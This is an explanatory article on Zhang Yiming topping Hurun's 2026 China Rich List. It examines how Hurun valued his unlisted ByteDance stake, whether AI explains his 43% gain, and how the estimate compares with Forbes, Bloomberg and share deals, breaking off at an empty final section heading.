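# ByteDance's AI business and Zhang Yiming's 43% wealth gain in the 2026 Hurun China Rich List

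## What did Hurun say about Zhang Yiming's fortune in October 2026?

On 27 October 2026, the Hurun Research Institute, a Shanghai publisher of rankings, named Zhang Yiming the richest person in China, with an estimated fortune of CNY 670 billion (about $100 billion). Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, attributed the past year's growth in that fortune to artificial intelligence. In 2012 Zhang founded ByteDance, the Beijing internet company that owns the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok and the AI assistant Doubao. He holds a little over a fifth of its shares, which are not publicly traded, so any estimate of his fortune depends on an estimate of the company's value.

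### The announcement

Hurun has published its China Rich List every year since 1999. For the 2026 edition, the Hurun Research Institute set a minimum of CNY 5 billion and calculated wealth from what people owned and what it was worth on 1 September. The figures it announced in late October were therefore eight weeks old.

Zhang's fortune grew by CNY 200 billion in a year, the largest gain of anyone on the list, from CNY 470 billion in the 2025 ranking (Tan, 2025) to CNY 670 billion. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Zhang Regains Crown as China's Richest Man on Hurun List* (2026) puts the increase at 42.6%, which most reports round to 43%. The total is also a record for China's richest person. The previous record was the CNY 530 billion held a year earlier by the bottled-water magnate Zhong Shanshan, as Xu (2025) reported in *Bottled Water Tycoon Zhong Shanshan Overtakes Zhang Yiming*. Hoogewerf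 expects China to have three people with a trillion yuan each within five years, and Zhang now has about two thirds of that amount.

The English-language press picked up Hoogewerf's explanation for the gain. In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026), he puts Zhang's fortune at $100 billion and describes the 43% rise as "almost all of it on the back of AI". In support, the story reports that Doubao is China's most used AI assistant. Fortune (2026) had described Doubao in much the same way in April, so that claim is fairly uncontroversial.

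The $100 billion figure is in dollars, but the 43% rise is in renminbi, which Hurun uses to calculate yearly changes, according to EconoTimes' *Zhang Yiming Tops Hurun's 2026 China Rich List at US$99.7 Billion* (2026). The renminbi gained on the dollar over the year. The Hurun Research Institute converted its CNY 5 billion threshold to $700 million in 2025 and to $740 million in 2026. At those rounded rates, Zhang's fortune rose from about $66 billion to about $99 billion, or roughly 50%. The extra few points come from the exchange rate rather than ByteDance, which is a good reason to use the renminbi figure.

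### Zhang and ByteDance

Zhang, who is 43, started ByteDance with a friend, Liang Rubo, in a rented apartment in Zhongguancun, a technology district of Beijing. According to Fortune, their first hit was Toutiao, a news aggregator. Douyin followed in 2016, and TikTok, its international sister app, a year later. Zhang stepped down as chief executive in 2021 but kept a large stake, which is what counts for a rich list. He first topped Hurun's ranking in October 2024, with $49.3 billion. Rogelberg (2024), in *TikTok's founder is now China's richest person*, counted him as the 18th person to top the list since 1999.

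ByteDance launched Doubao a little over three years ago, when the company was already enormous. Fortune credits short video, above all TikTok, with the growth that took ByteDance to a $400 billion valuation and made it, for a while, the world's most valuable start-up. The video business has stayed strong since. *张一鸣再成首富背后，是中国互联网进入“字节时间”* (巴九灵, 2026), a column on the business site Wu Xiaobo Channel, cites research by the bank Nomura showing that ByteDance's products accounted for 40% of the time users spent in China's fifty biggest apps, against 29.1% for Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. In July 2026, people spent more total time in Douyin than in WeChat for the first time.

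Hurun had to estimate the value of ByteDance, which is mostly a very large and still growing video business with a young AI business beside it, so "almost all" is a strong claim.

### Hurun

Hoogewerf is a British-born former auditor who moved to Shanghai in the 1990s. According to the newsletter asiabits, he began tracking fortunes when wealth was still a taboo subject in China. The firm is named after his Chinese name, Hu Run. It is a commercial publisher with no official standing, and the China Rich List is one of its dozens of products, which include rankings of philanthropists, brands, art, international schools and restaurant chains. Hurun published the 2025 rich list in association with a brand of baijiu, a Chinese grain spirit.

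The figures are a publisher's estimates, not audited accounts, though this does not make them unreliable. According to AP, Hurun cross-checks its information with entrepreneurs, regulators and industry experts, among others, and acknowledges that the method has limits. One limit, EconoTimes reports, is that it may miss or undervalue people whose holdings are hard to identify. That is not much of a concern with Zhang, because his holdings are roughly known, but their price is uncertain.

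Hurun also keeps a list of "unicorns", which the Hurun Research Institute defines as start-ups that were founded in the 2000s, are worth at least $1 billion and have not yet gone public. ByteDance is the largest in China. Zhang's fortune is hard to measure because the company has not gone public.

### What it means to value a company nobody can buy on an exchange

A valuation is the price put on a whole company, usually calculated from the price of a few of its shares. If a company has 1,000 shares and somebody buys ten of them at $50 each, the company is valued at $50,000, although only $500 has changed hands and nobody has offered to buy the rest. A listed company's valuation also extrapolates from a few shares to all of them, but it is updated throughout the trading day, using a public price set by thousands of buyers and sellers with money at stake.

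An unlisted company has no such common price, so several valuations can circulate at once, and no single one is correct. Investors might trade shares at one price while the company offers to buy shares back from its staff at another. A fund that has held its shares for years might record them in its accounts at a third. Someone who has seen no sale can still estimate a value from the company's profits and the share prices of similar listed companies. These figures differ partly because the deals happen on different dates, and partly because a seller in a hurry accepts less and a buyer who gets special rights pays more.

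Zhang's own fortune shows how far apart the answers can be. Forbes put it at $69.3 billion in January 2026, according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tops Forbes China Rich List as AI newcomer debuts*. Hurun's global ranking, with a snapshot date of 15 January, had him at $79 billion, as reported in The Standard's *Elon Musk secures worlds richest title in Hurun Global Rich List 2026*. It was the same man in the same month, and the two figures are $9.7 billion apart. If the whole gap came from the price of ByteDance, and both compilers gave Zhang about a fifth of the company, they disagreed about its value by nearly $50 billion. (They may also have assumed different stakes, or one may have taken something off because the shares are hard to sell.)

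In a Securities Times report on the list, which appears on 凤凰网's *胡润百富榜* (2026), Hoogewerf compares ByteDance at CNY 3.3 trillion with Tencent at CNY 3.2 trillion. He uses the same Chinese word, "market value", for both, although Tencent's figure is a market price and ByteDance's is Hurun's estimate. Two careful estimators could easily differ by more than ByteDance's 3% lead.

Hurun calculates a founder's wealth by multiplying the founder's stake by the company's valuation. For someone who owns a fifth of ByteDance, every CNY 100 billion added to the valuation adds CNY 20 billion. Zhang can become billions richer on paper without selling shares or receiving a dividend, if others trade even a small block of shares at a higher price. According to the Securities Times, Hurun thinks his fortune grew further between the September snapshot and the October announcement, as AI wealth rose generally.

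Zhang's paper gains are real in that he could borrow against the shares or sell some of them. He could hardly sell all of them at the quoted price, because offering a fifth of the company would push the price down. Paper gains can also disappear quickly. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, was worth more than CNY 130 billion at one point after the company listed in August 2026, but the new list puts his wealth at CNY 69.5 billion.

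### Two claims in one sentence

Hoogewerf's remark makes two claims, one about how much ByteDance's value rose and one about why. The first is that ByteDance was worth a great deal more in September 2026 than a year before. Nearly all of Zhang's money is in ByteDance, so his fortune could hardly have grown by 43% unless the company's value or his stake in it had increased. The prices paid for ByteDance shares provide at least a rough check. If buyers have been paying much more than in 2025, Hurun is right about the direction of the change and perhaps about the amount.

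The second claim, that almost all of the gain came from AI, needs a different kind of evidence. If that is true, a ByteDance with Douyin and TikTok but no Doubao, and no AI models to sell to other companies, would have been worth about the same in September 2026 as in September 2025. No one can observe that company, so the claim can only be tested indirectly, by looking at how much the older businesses grew over that year, what the AI business earns, and what investors thought they were buying.

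Doubao's popularity is weak evidence of how much it contributes to ByteDance's valuation. The most used assistant in the country can still lose money. Investors may pay for the users anyway because they expect profits later, in which case Doubao could account for a large part of the valuation before it earns anything. That explanation needs evidence that investors reasoned this way, which a ranking of AI assistants by use cannot provide.

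It is also unclear whether Hurun meant anything so strong, since its Chinese statements are more cautious than the English one. 东南网's *6700亿元！张一鸣再次成为中国首富，刷新中国首富财富纪录* (2026), a long extract from Hurun's Chinese release on a Fujian news site, describes the growth in Zhang's wealth as "benefiting from" progress in the AI business, which pushed the company's valuation higher. The extract does not include the phrase "almost all". 巴九灵 quotes a comment by Hoogewerf that uses the Chinese equivalent of the phrase, but to say that almost all of Zhang's wealth comes from *ByteDance*. Hoogewerf then says that progress in AI has led the market to reassess the company.

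These statements are quite different. It is close to a matter of fact that almost all of the fortune is ByteDance stock. It is plausible that AI made investors reconsider ByteDance, and this would be true whether AI accounted for a third of the gain or nine tenths. Hoogewerf commits to a proportion only in the English version, and neither version includes a calculation. The English sentence may just be a looser version of the Chinese ones, but it is the one that spread, and it is specific enough to test.

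Hurun's own account gives some reason for doubt. According to EconoTimes, the institute cited revenue from Douyin and TikTok alongside Doubao in explaining ByteDance's performance. 巴九灵 similarly calls products like Doubao "an important reference variable" in the new valuation, arguing that investors now see ByteDance as both a giant source of internet traffic and a leading AI developer. On that view, each business makes the other more valuable, since an assistant is worth more to a company that can offer it to hundreds of millions of people, and it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each.

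Hurun valued the Doubao brand at CNY 8.5 billion in its August 2026 ranking of the most valuable domestic and foreign brands in China, according to the Shanghai government's *AI-generated content emerges as industry on China brands list* (2026). That is about a quarter of one percent of the CNY 3.3 trillion at which Hurun valued the whole company a few days later. But the brand value is an estimate of what the name is worth and excludes the models, the computing capacity and the business of selling both to other companies, so ByteDance could still have a large AI business.

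## How does the 2026 ranking compare with the year before?

In October 2025 Zhang was second, CNY 60 billion behind Zhong Shanshan, founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring. A year later he was CNY 260 billion ahead. Hurun's Global Rich List of March 2026 provides another data point between the two.

| Hurun list | Zhang (CNY billion) | Zhong (CNY billion) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Rich List, October 2024 | 350 | 340 | Zhang, by 10 |
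| China Rich List, October 2025 | 470 | 530 | Zhong, by 60 |
| Global Rich List, March 2026 | 550 | 515 | Zhang, by 35 |
| China Rich List, October 2026 | 670 | 410 | Zhang, by 260 |

The 2024 figures are from *ByteDance's Zhang Yiming Is First Self-Made Millennial Billionaire* (Xu, 2024), and the March 2026 figures are from the Hong Kong financial site Finet (2026).

Zhang topped the China list for the second time in October 2026, so reports that he "reclaimed" first place are correct. By Hurun's own estimate, though, he had been China's richest person again since at least the global list's January snapshot. He was also the richest Chinese person on the March 2025 global list, with CNY 435 billion, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder debuts on Hurun Global Rich List above OpenAI counterpart*. Zhong led only one of these five rankings.

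The global list also shows roughly when Zhang's gain came. Of the CNY 200 billion, 80 billion came in the four and a half months to mid-January and 120 billion in the next seven and a half months. That is a fairly even CNY 16 to 18 billion a month, though his wealth could have jumped suddenly between valuations.

### Did Zhang need Zhong's loss?

Zhang's CNY 670 billion would have put him first even if Zhong had kept his record wealth of CNY 530 billion. To stay first, Zhong would have needed to grow more than 26% richer in a year when the total wealth on the list rose by 7%. Zhang had already passed that record by January, when Zhong had lost only CNY 15 billion. Zhong then lost another CNY 105 billion, which widened Zhang's lead.

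But Zhang would also have ranked first if his fortune had stayed at CNY 470 billion, ahead of Zhong at 410 billion and everyone else. His rank therefore doesn't show how much ByteDance's value rose, let alone what AI contributed. Any evidence of that has to come from his 43% gain.

### Why Zhong's fortune rose and fell

Most of Zhong's money is in two listed companies, Nongfu Spring and Wantai Biological Pharmacy, which makes tests for infectious diseases, so his fortune has swung widely with their share prices. In February 2024, consumers accused Nongfu Spring of disloyalty to China because of its bottle designs (ABC News, *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming tops China's rich list*, 2024). The company's shares fell 40%, according to Hurun (2024), and Zhong lost first place to Zhang even though Wantai had a good year.

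He then gained CNY 190 billion, or 56%, by the 2025 list. Xu credits strong sales of Nongfu's red-bottled water and of newer drinks such as Oriental Leaf tea. City News Service (2025) also cites the recovery of Hong Kong stocks, which helped take Nongfu's market value to a record CNY 520 billion. Both explanations are plausible. The main Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen indices had risen 40 to 50% in a year, so even the owner of an ordinary listed company could have become much richer.

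Zhong lost CNY 120 billion, or 23%, in 2026. Hurun attributes the loss to a fall in Wantai's share price and considers Nongfu's water business sound, according to the Securities Times. But Nongfu makes up about 80% of his fortune, according to the same report, so Wantai seems unlikely to explain most of the loss.

The market values in 东方财富网's *钟睒睒位列胡润百富榜第二位，财富一年缩水1200亿元* (2026) confirm that Wantai is not enough. The company was worth CNY 99.1 billion at its 2025 peak and CNY 29.4 billion on 27 October 2026. Even if Zhong had owned every share, and the company had gone from its peak to nothing, he would have lost less than CNY 120 billion. Nongfu fell from a peak of HK$630.9 billion to HK$459.8 billion, a drop of 27%. If it made up 80% of his fortune in both years, his stake went from about CNY 424 billion to CNY 328 billion, which would account for four fifths of the loss. (This is rough,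 since Hurun rounds the 80% and City News Service gives "over 80 percent" for 2025.)

Hurun can still be right that the water business is healthy, because a company's share price can fall while its sales hold steady. That seems to have happened across the industry. Luan (2026), in *胡润百富榜食品饮料富豪身价集体缩水 都是股价惹的祸*, reports that the leading food and drink fortunes on the list all shrank, and blames share prices.

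The episode is a reason for caution about Hurun's short explanations in general. For Zhong, Hurun named what looks like the smaller cause and omitted the larger one, which readers can check against public share prices. Hurun's explanation for ByteDance, "almost all of it on the back of AI", is similarly short, but the company has no public share price to check it against.

### How Hurun's explanation for Zhang changed

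When Zhang first topped the list in October 2024, Hurun pointed to ByteDance's revenue and TikTok's American users rather than AI. Revenue had grown 30% to a record $110 billion, and TikTok was approaching 200 million users in the United States. *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming jumps to top of China's rich list* (2024), a Reuters story carried by VnExpress, also says that revenue growth helped increase his fortune. Hoogewerf said that year that there were "no significant AI entrepreneurs on the list yet".

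By March 2025, AI had become the explanation for Zhang's rise, which The Standard's report on that month's global list attributed to ByteDance's growing valuation, "driven by its AI business". The October 2025 China list came with much the same explanation, and in October 2026 Hoogewerf went further, attributing "almost all" of the rise to AI.

Zhang's fortune also rose 43% in 2024, from CNY 245 billion to CNY 350 billion, and Hurun explained that gain without mentioning AI. A gain of this size at ByteDance is therefore not in itself evidence that AI caused it. The 2026 explanation could still be right, because a company can grow for different reasons in different years.

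The two explanations also cover some of the same gain. The Standard reports that Zhang's wealth on the March 2025 list was up 76% in a year, which implies that he started from about CNY 247 billion in early 2024. His wealth was CNY 350 billion by 30 August 2024, the snapshot date of that year's China list. More than half of the gain that The Standard credits to AI had therefore happened by the end of August, and in October Hurun had attributed that part to revenue.

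Between the two lists, in January 2025, cheap AI models from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek set off a sell-off in AI stocks. Large Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt the models, and investors may well have looked at ByteDance differently after that. AI may also have simply become the obvious explanation for any Chinese technology fortune, and the rankings aren't enough to tell which was the case.

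Comparing Zhang with the rest of the list is more useful, because it takes out some of the general movement of markets.

| China Rich List | Change in Zhang's fortune | Change in the list's total wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | +43% | −10% |
| 2025 | +34% | +42% |
| 2026 | +43% | +7% |

The totals include newcomers and exclude people who dropped off the list, so they don't measure exactly how existing fortunes changed. Still, the AI explanation looks weakest for 2025, when Zhang's fortune grew more slowly than the list as a whole and a stock market boom could explain most of his gain. The boom was over in 2026. If Zhang's fortune had grown at the list's 7% that year, he would have gained CNY 33 billion. Most of the other CNY 167 billion must be due to something particular to ByteDance, or at least to companies like it, and AI is a reasonable candidate.

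### Who else gained and lost in 2026

The 2026 list has a record 1,529 people on it, with a combined wealth of CNY 32 trillion, up CNY 2.1 trillion from the year before. The ten largest gainers, newcomers included, accounted for 56% of that increase. The Securities Times counts 785 people whose wealth grew, including 263 newcomers, and 911 whose wealth shrank or stayed the same, including 167 who dropped off the list.

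Hurun estimates that about 160 people on the 2026 list, or one in ten, owe their fortunes to AI. Fortune reports that Hoogewerf calls AI "the biggest single wealth engine on this list". No one whose main business was AI appeared on the lists of 2019 or earlier.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, entered the China list in seventh place with CNY 280 billion. Hurun's global list of March 2025 had estimated his fortune at nearly three times that of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, who had CNY 13 billion, so the estimate for Liang has grown about sevenfold since then. Two founders of Zhipu, another developer of large AI models, also joined the list, with CNY 39.5 billion and CNY 27.5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's *2026胡润百富榜* (2026).

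Suppliers of AI hardware also did well. Chen Tianshi, whose company Cambricon designs AI chips, gained CNY 25 billion and came tenth with CNY 205 billion. Wang Weixiu and his son Wang Xiaodong gained CNY 82 billion from Zhongji Innolight, which makes the optical parts that carry data inside AI data centres. *AI fuels Chinese tech executives' climb in wealth rankings* (Liu, 2026) reports that the wealth of Zhu Yiming, founder of the memory-chip maker ChangXin, rose 808% to CNY 109 billion. ChangXin was worth CNY 4 trillion at one point, more than either ByteDance or Tencent. Investors were paying high prices for Chinese AI businesses and their suppliers in 2026, which makes it more plausible that they also valued ByteDance more highly because of AI.

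However, the second-largest gain on the list came from shipbuilding, not AI. Fan Hongwei and her husband, who run Hengli Group, built their business in textiles and chemicals and went into shipbuilding four years ago. Orders for very large oil tankers and a stock market listing lifted their joint fortune from CNY 112 billion to CNY 302 billion, and they came sixth. Their gain of CNY 190 billion is nearly as large as Zhang's. (Yicai Global also gives CNY 112 billion as the size of the gain, which looks like a mistake, since it says their fortune almost tripled.) Demand for electric vehicles and energy storage also added CNY 55 billion to the fortune of Robin Zeng, chairman of the battery maker CATL, who came third.

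Hoogewerf describes the year as "a two-speed economy", in which AI, chips and robotics surged while consumer, property and traditional manufacturing fortunes shrank. For the first time, no mainland property developer is in the top hundred. Lei Jun, the chairman of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, had the biggest fall, as his wealth halved to $25.1 billion. A year earlier he had made the largest gain on the list, CNY 196 billion, thanks to Xiaomi's cars and more expensive phones. He has now lost most of that gain.

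### What happened to Pony Ma?

Pony Ma, the founder of Tencent, is the closest comparison to Zhang. Both men made their money from Chinese internet companies that depend on huge audiences and sell advertising. Tencent also invests in AI and was among the companies that rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025. In the October 2025 ranking, the two men's fortunes were almost equal, at CNY 470 billion for Zhang and CNY 465 billion for Ma.

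A year later, Zhang and Ma were CNY 324 billion apart. Ma lost CNY 119 billion, about 26% of his fortune, and fell from third place to fourth with CNY 346 billion. According to Hurun, as reported by the Securities Times, the loss came from a temporary fall in Hong Kong share valuations, while Tencent's games, advertising and financial technology businesses remained sound.

Having an AI business was evidently not enough to make every Chinese internet founder richer in 2026. Zhang's wealth may have risen when that of Tencent's founder did not because investors thought ByteDance was ahead in AI, which would support Hoogewerf's view. ByteDance may also have grown faster in its older businesses. Pricing may be part of the reason too, since Tencent's Hong Kong shares could fall as soon as investors turned against internet stocks, while ByteDance had no listed shares for them to sell.

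## How does Hurun value a stake in an unlisted company?

Hurun's estimate of Zhang's fortune, CNY 670 billion, depends on his stake in ByteDance and the company's valuation on the snapshot date, 1 September 2026. Yicai Global reports a stake of more than 20% and a valuation of CNY 3.3 trillion. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from the valuation.

### Listed peers or recent deals

For the 2026 list, Hurun valued private companies by comparing them with listed peers and applying their industries' price-to-earnings ratios, according to EconoTimes. A price-to-earnings ratio is a company's valuation divided by its yearly net profit. If listed internet companies trade at 15 times their profits and an unlisted one earns CNY 10 billion a year, this method gives it a value of CNY 150 billion.

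Hurun can also use the price of the latest deal in a company's own shares. According to Slkor Micro Semicon's blog post *Hurun China 500 Most Valuable Private Companies 2024* (2025), Hurun values some companies in the China 500, its ranking of the most valuable private-sector firms, by their latest funding round or by comparison with listed peers. In its own short description of the ranking, the Hurun Research Institute mentions only listed peers.

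In practice, Hurun seems to mostly keep the price from a company's last deal until there is another one. In its July 2025 unicorn ranking, Hurun (2025) counted 1,523 companies, of which 203 were new. Another 1,073 had the same valuation as a year earlier, which is four in five of the returning companies. If Hurun had revalued every unicorn against its listed peers, whose share prices move every day, hardly any valuations would have stayed the same.

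Hurun probably valued ByteDance from deals too. It attributed Pony Ma's 26% loss to Hong Kong share prices rather than Tencent's business. If Tencent's profits held steady, its profit multiple fell by about a quarter. If Hurun had cut ByteDance's multiple by as much, the company's profits would have had to almost double for its valuation to rise 43%. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Hurun used the prices investors were paying.

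The size of the valuation supports the same conclusion. ByteDance made a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *TikTok billionaire usurps Ambani as Asia’s second-richest person* (2026), so Hurun valued it at about ten times that profit. Ke Yan, a technology analyst in Singapore, thought ByteDance still looked cheap in June, when investors were already valuing it at around that level. This suggests that listed peers had higher multiples, in which case a comparison with them would have given a higher figure. That figure would also have depended heavily on which peers Hurun chose, since each extra point on the multiple adds about $50 billion to ByteDance's valuation and about $10 billion to Zhang's wealth.

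Neither method values ByteDance's AI business separately, because a share price and a multiple of total profit both cover the whole company. Hoogewerf's "almost all of it on the back of AI" is therefore his interpretation of why the price rose, not a result of the valuation as Hurun describes it.

### Families, debts and hidden assets

Hurun's main list combines the wealth of couples and families into single entries, while its list of the richest women counts only each woman's share of her family's wealth. A combined entry can make a fortune look larger than any one person's, but this doesn't seem to affect Zhang. Caproasia's *Hurun China Rich List 2025* (2025), which reproduces that year's top hundred entries, lists him alone, while the Alibaba founder Jack Ma appears with "& Family".

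Debt is harder to assess, and EconoTimes' account of the method doesn't mention it. ByteDance's borrowing should already be reflected in the valuation, because buyers of shares pay for what is left after the company's debts. But if Zhang personally owed CNY 50 billion on loans secured against his shares, his net worth would be CNY 50 billion lower, and an outsider might never know. There is no sign that Hurun deducted any personal debt, since CNY 670 billion is roughly the full value of the stake.

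In a BBC interview quoted by the China Speakers Bureau, Hoogewerf compared his list to the tip of an iceberg and estimated that he missed at least half of the truly wealthy because he counted only published assets. Someone unknown to Hurun could in principle be richer than Zhang, although a fortune of more than CNY 670 billion would be hard to hide.

For a much smaller November 2026 ranking of former Procter & Gamble employees in China, the Hurun Research Institute counted only listed shares that anyone could verify. That rule would exclude Zhang's stake in ByteDance, which is unlisted. Hurun accepts less certainty on the rich list so that it can include people with fortunes in unlisted companies.

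### Rebuilding the figure

Dividing CNY 670 billion by CNY 3.3 trillion gives 20.3%, which fits the reported stake of more than 20%. The calculation is then:

CNY 3.3 trillion × 20.3% = CNY 670 billion

The 20.3% is an inference. Hurun rounds its valuation, and a figure from CNY 3.25 trillion to CNY 3.35 trillion would appear as CNY 3.3 trillion, so the stake could be between 20.0% and 20.6%. Zhang may also own other assets. If his stake were exactly 20%, it would be worth CNY 660 billion, and the remaining CNY 10 billion would have to come from those assets.

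The same calculation works for 2025, when Hurun put Zhang's fortune at CNY 470 billion. If he owned 20.3% of ByteDance then too, Hurun must have valued the company at about CNY 2.3 trillion, or $325 billion. This figure is also an inference, but it is close to the valuation ByteDance used when it offered to buy back shares from staff in 2025, which is further reason to think that Hurun bases its valuations on deals.

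This calculation assumes that Zhang's stake stayed the same, but it may have changed. When a company buys back shares and cancels them, the remaining shareholders own a slightly larger percentage, and when it issues new shares to staff, existing shareholders own a smaller one. If Zhang held 20% in 2025, the implied rise in ByteDance's valuation would be 40%, and if he held 21%, it would be 47%. The valuation therefore probably rose by roughly the same percentage as his fortune.

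### The currency effect

Hurun's own dollar figures allow a more exact measure of the exchange rate's part in the gain. Zhang's fortune grew 51%, from $65.9 billion on the 2025 list, according to Caproasia, to $99.7 billion in 2026.

The renminbi rose about 6% against the dollar between the two lists, from an implied rate of 7.13 per dollar to 6.72. Combined with the 43% increase in renminbi, this raised Zhang's wealth by about 51% in dollars. At the 2025 exchange rate, his CNY 670 billion would have been worth $93.9 billion, so about $28 billion of his $33.8 billion gain came from the larger renminbi figure and nearly $6 billion from the exchange rate.

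For comparison with share deals priced in dollars, the right figure is 51% rather than 43%.

### Why the Unicorn Index shows a 60% rise

Hurun had already published the CNY 3.3 trillion valuation in its Global Unicorn Index on 25 June 2026. *China's ByteDance, Ant Group, Shein Rank Among Top 10* (Dou, 2026) reports that Hurun described ByteDance's value as up 60%. The index ranked ByteDance third in the world at $485 billion, behind the American AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

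The two percentages end at the same valuation but start from different ones. A 60% rise to $485 billion implies a valuation of about $303 billion in the previous index. Hurun published that index in July 2025, with a cut-off date of 1 January and updates for significant changes. The release gave no figure for ByteDance but named it between SpaceX, at $350 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, which would put its valuation in that range if the companies were listed by rank. *Global unicorn valuation 2025* (2025), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, also puts ByteDance at $300 billion. By the September snapshot for the rich list, Hurun's implied valuation had risen to $325 billion, so the increase from there to $485 billion was smaller.

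Currency explains the rest of the difference. Hurun seems to calculate changes in the Unicorn Index in dollars, because the index's total value rose from $5.6 trillion to $7.9 trillion, which roughly fits the 43% growth that Dou reports for it. In renminbi, the growth would have been about 35%. The 60% should therefore be compared with the 51% rise in Zhang's dollar fortune. The exchange rate accounts for about half of the gap between the 60% and Zhang's 43% gain, and the earlier, lower starting price accounts for the other half.

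The June index also suggests that Hurun's valuation of ByteDance didn't change over the summer. Zhang's CNY 550 billion on the global list implies a valuation of about CNY 2.7 trillion in mid-January, again assuming a 20.3% stake. Hurun had raised this to CNY 3.3 trillion by 25 June and used the same rounded figure for 1 September. By late June, Hurun's figures probably already included the full CNY 120 billion that Zhang gained between the two rich lists. Hurun may have checked the valuation again in September and found no reason to change it, but the valuation behind the October headline could be much older than the list's snapshot date.

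In June, according to Dou, Hoogewerf attributed the growth in the unicorns' total value entirely to the AI boom. This explanation was as sweeping as his October one, and "entirely" is hard to take literally because the value of Shein, an online fashion retailer, rose 34% in the same index, to CNY 456 billion.

### What Bloomberg and Forbes assume

The Bloomberg Billionaires Index put Zhang at $92.8 billion in early June 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today. Bloomberg looked at the values that large investors, including BlackRock, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, placed on their ByteDance shares, then took 10% off for risk.

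That discount was 25% until 2 June. Bloomberg introduced it after the US House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2024 to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app. Bloomberg cut the discount after ByteDance finished transferring parts of its US business to American investors and investors published their first valuations since the deal. Zhang's estimated fortune rose by more than $24 billion.

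Much of that jump came from a change in Bloomberg's discount, not from AI. Bloomberg cut the discount it applied to ByteDance's value from 25% to 10%, so it counted 90 cents of every dollar instead of 75, a fifth more. Zhang's fortune before the change was at most about $69 billion. If nearly all of that was ByteDance stock, the smaller discount added about $14 billion, and higher valuations by investors added the other $10 billion or so.

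Hurun's figures are consistent with no discount, though a 10% discount would also be possible if Zhang owned 22.6% of the company, which is also "more than 20%". Without its discount, Bloomberg's estimate would have been about $103 billion, close to the roughly $98 billion that a 20.3% stake was worth at Hurun's June valuation. Hurun and Bloomberg therefore broadly agreed on what investors thought ByteDance was worth, and differed more over how much to deduct for political risk.

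Forbes gave a much lower figure of $69.3 billion for Zhang on 9 June, less than a week after Bloomberg's figure appeared, according to Minh Huy (2026), in *5 richest billionaires in China, TikTok's "father" in top 30 global*. Forbes had given the same figure in January. It was still the same on 25 July, according to Khương Duy (2026), in *5 richest billionaires in China own more than 251 billion USD*. Over the same period, Hurun's valuation of ByteDance rose by about a fifth, and Bloomberg's estimate of Zhang's fortune rose by more than a third in a single revision.

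Forbes may have kept an old price. Assuming a 20.3% stake, its figure implies a valuation of $341 billion for ByteDance, which is much closer to Hurun's implied valuation for September 2025 than to the one for June 2026. Forbes could also have started from a recent price and applied a discount of about 30%. The two estimates were almost identical before Bloomberg's revision in June.

For comparison, the table shows the ByteDance valuation each estimate implies if Zhang owned 20.3% throughout. Bloomberg and Forbes may have used a different stake.

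| Compiler | Date of estimate | Zhang's fortune ($ billion) | Implied value of ByteDance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurun, China list | 1 September 2025 | 65.9 | 325 |
| Hurun, global list | 15 January 2026 | 79 | 389 |
| Forbes | January to July 2026 | 69.3 | 341 |
| Bloomberg | Early June 2026 | 92.8 | 457, or 508 without the discount |
| Hurun, China list | 1 September 2026 | 99.7 | 491 |

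Hurun's estimate is the highest of the three, but Bloomberg's is close enough to make $100 billion look reasonable. The 43% gain is less certain. Forbes showed no gain between January and late July, and most of June's jump in Bloomberg's index came from a change in how Bloomberg treated political risk.

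## What have buyers paid for ByteDance shares since 2025?

Since the start of 2025, ByteDance has offered to buy back its own shares at prices that value the company at $312 billion to $400 billion. In secondary sales, where one investor sells existing shares to another, sellers have asked for prices that value it at $550 billion or more. Hurun's valuation of about $490 billion is higher than any buyback valuation and lower than most of the secondary valuations reported in 2026. The size of Zhang's gain therefore depends on which kind of price Hurun used and whether it used the same kind in both years.

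### The buybacks of 2025

ByteDance offers to buy shares from its staff about twice a year, because the shares are not listed on an exchange. In March 2025 it offered employees in the United States $189.90 a share, up from about $181 six months earlier. That valued the company at about $312 billion, according to The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation*. In the autumn ByteDance raised the price by 5.5%, to $200.41. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025), a Reuters story, puts the new valuation at more than $330 billion.

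Dividing $330 billion by $200.41 gives about 1.65 billion shares. Each $100 billion of valuation is therefore worth about $60 a share.

Many private companies, including SpaceX and OpenAI, pay for buybacks with outside investors' money. ByteDance uses its own cash, so no outsider had to agree that it was worth $330 billion. Wu reported for Reuters that ByteDance made its existing investors an offer at a similar valuation in November 2025.

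Some of those investors had already valued ByteDance higher in their own accounts. SoftBank's Vision Fund valued it at more than $400 billion in December 2024, according to The Standard's *TikTok owner ByteDance is tech darling again with US400 billion plus valuation*. Fidelity valued it at more than $410 billion and T. Rowe Price at more than $450 billion. Nobody bought shares at these valuations, but they show that some large shareholders thought ByteDance was worth much more than its buyback price well before the 2025 rich list.

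### The auction of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, Bank of China Group Investment, an early investor in ByteDance, auctioned a block of its shares. It asked for roughly $200 million, which valued ByteDance at $360 billion. Cao and Fan report in *ByteDance's valuation soars to US$480b in share auction* that as many as seven bidders took part. Capital Today, a Chinese venture capital firm led by Kathy Xu, won the auction and paid roughly $300 million, at a valuation of $480 billion.

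The winning valuation was 33% above the asking level and 45% above the valuation in the staff buyback that began in September, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok owner ByteDance's valuation hits $480bn after share sale (report)*. Capital Today paid about $290 a share when ByteDance was paying its staff $200 a share.

Still, $300 million buys only about 0.06% of a $480 billion company, and Zhang's stake is more than 300 times as large. One of Cao and Fan's sources called the deal one of the year's largest secondary trades in ByteDance shares, so even the best evidence of what outsiders would pay comes from a tiny fraction of the company.

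### Sales and estimates in 2026

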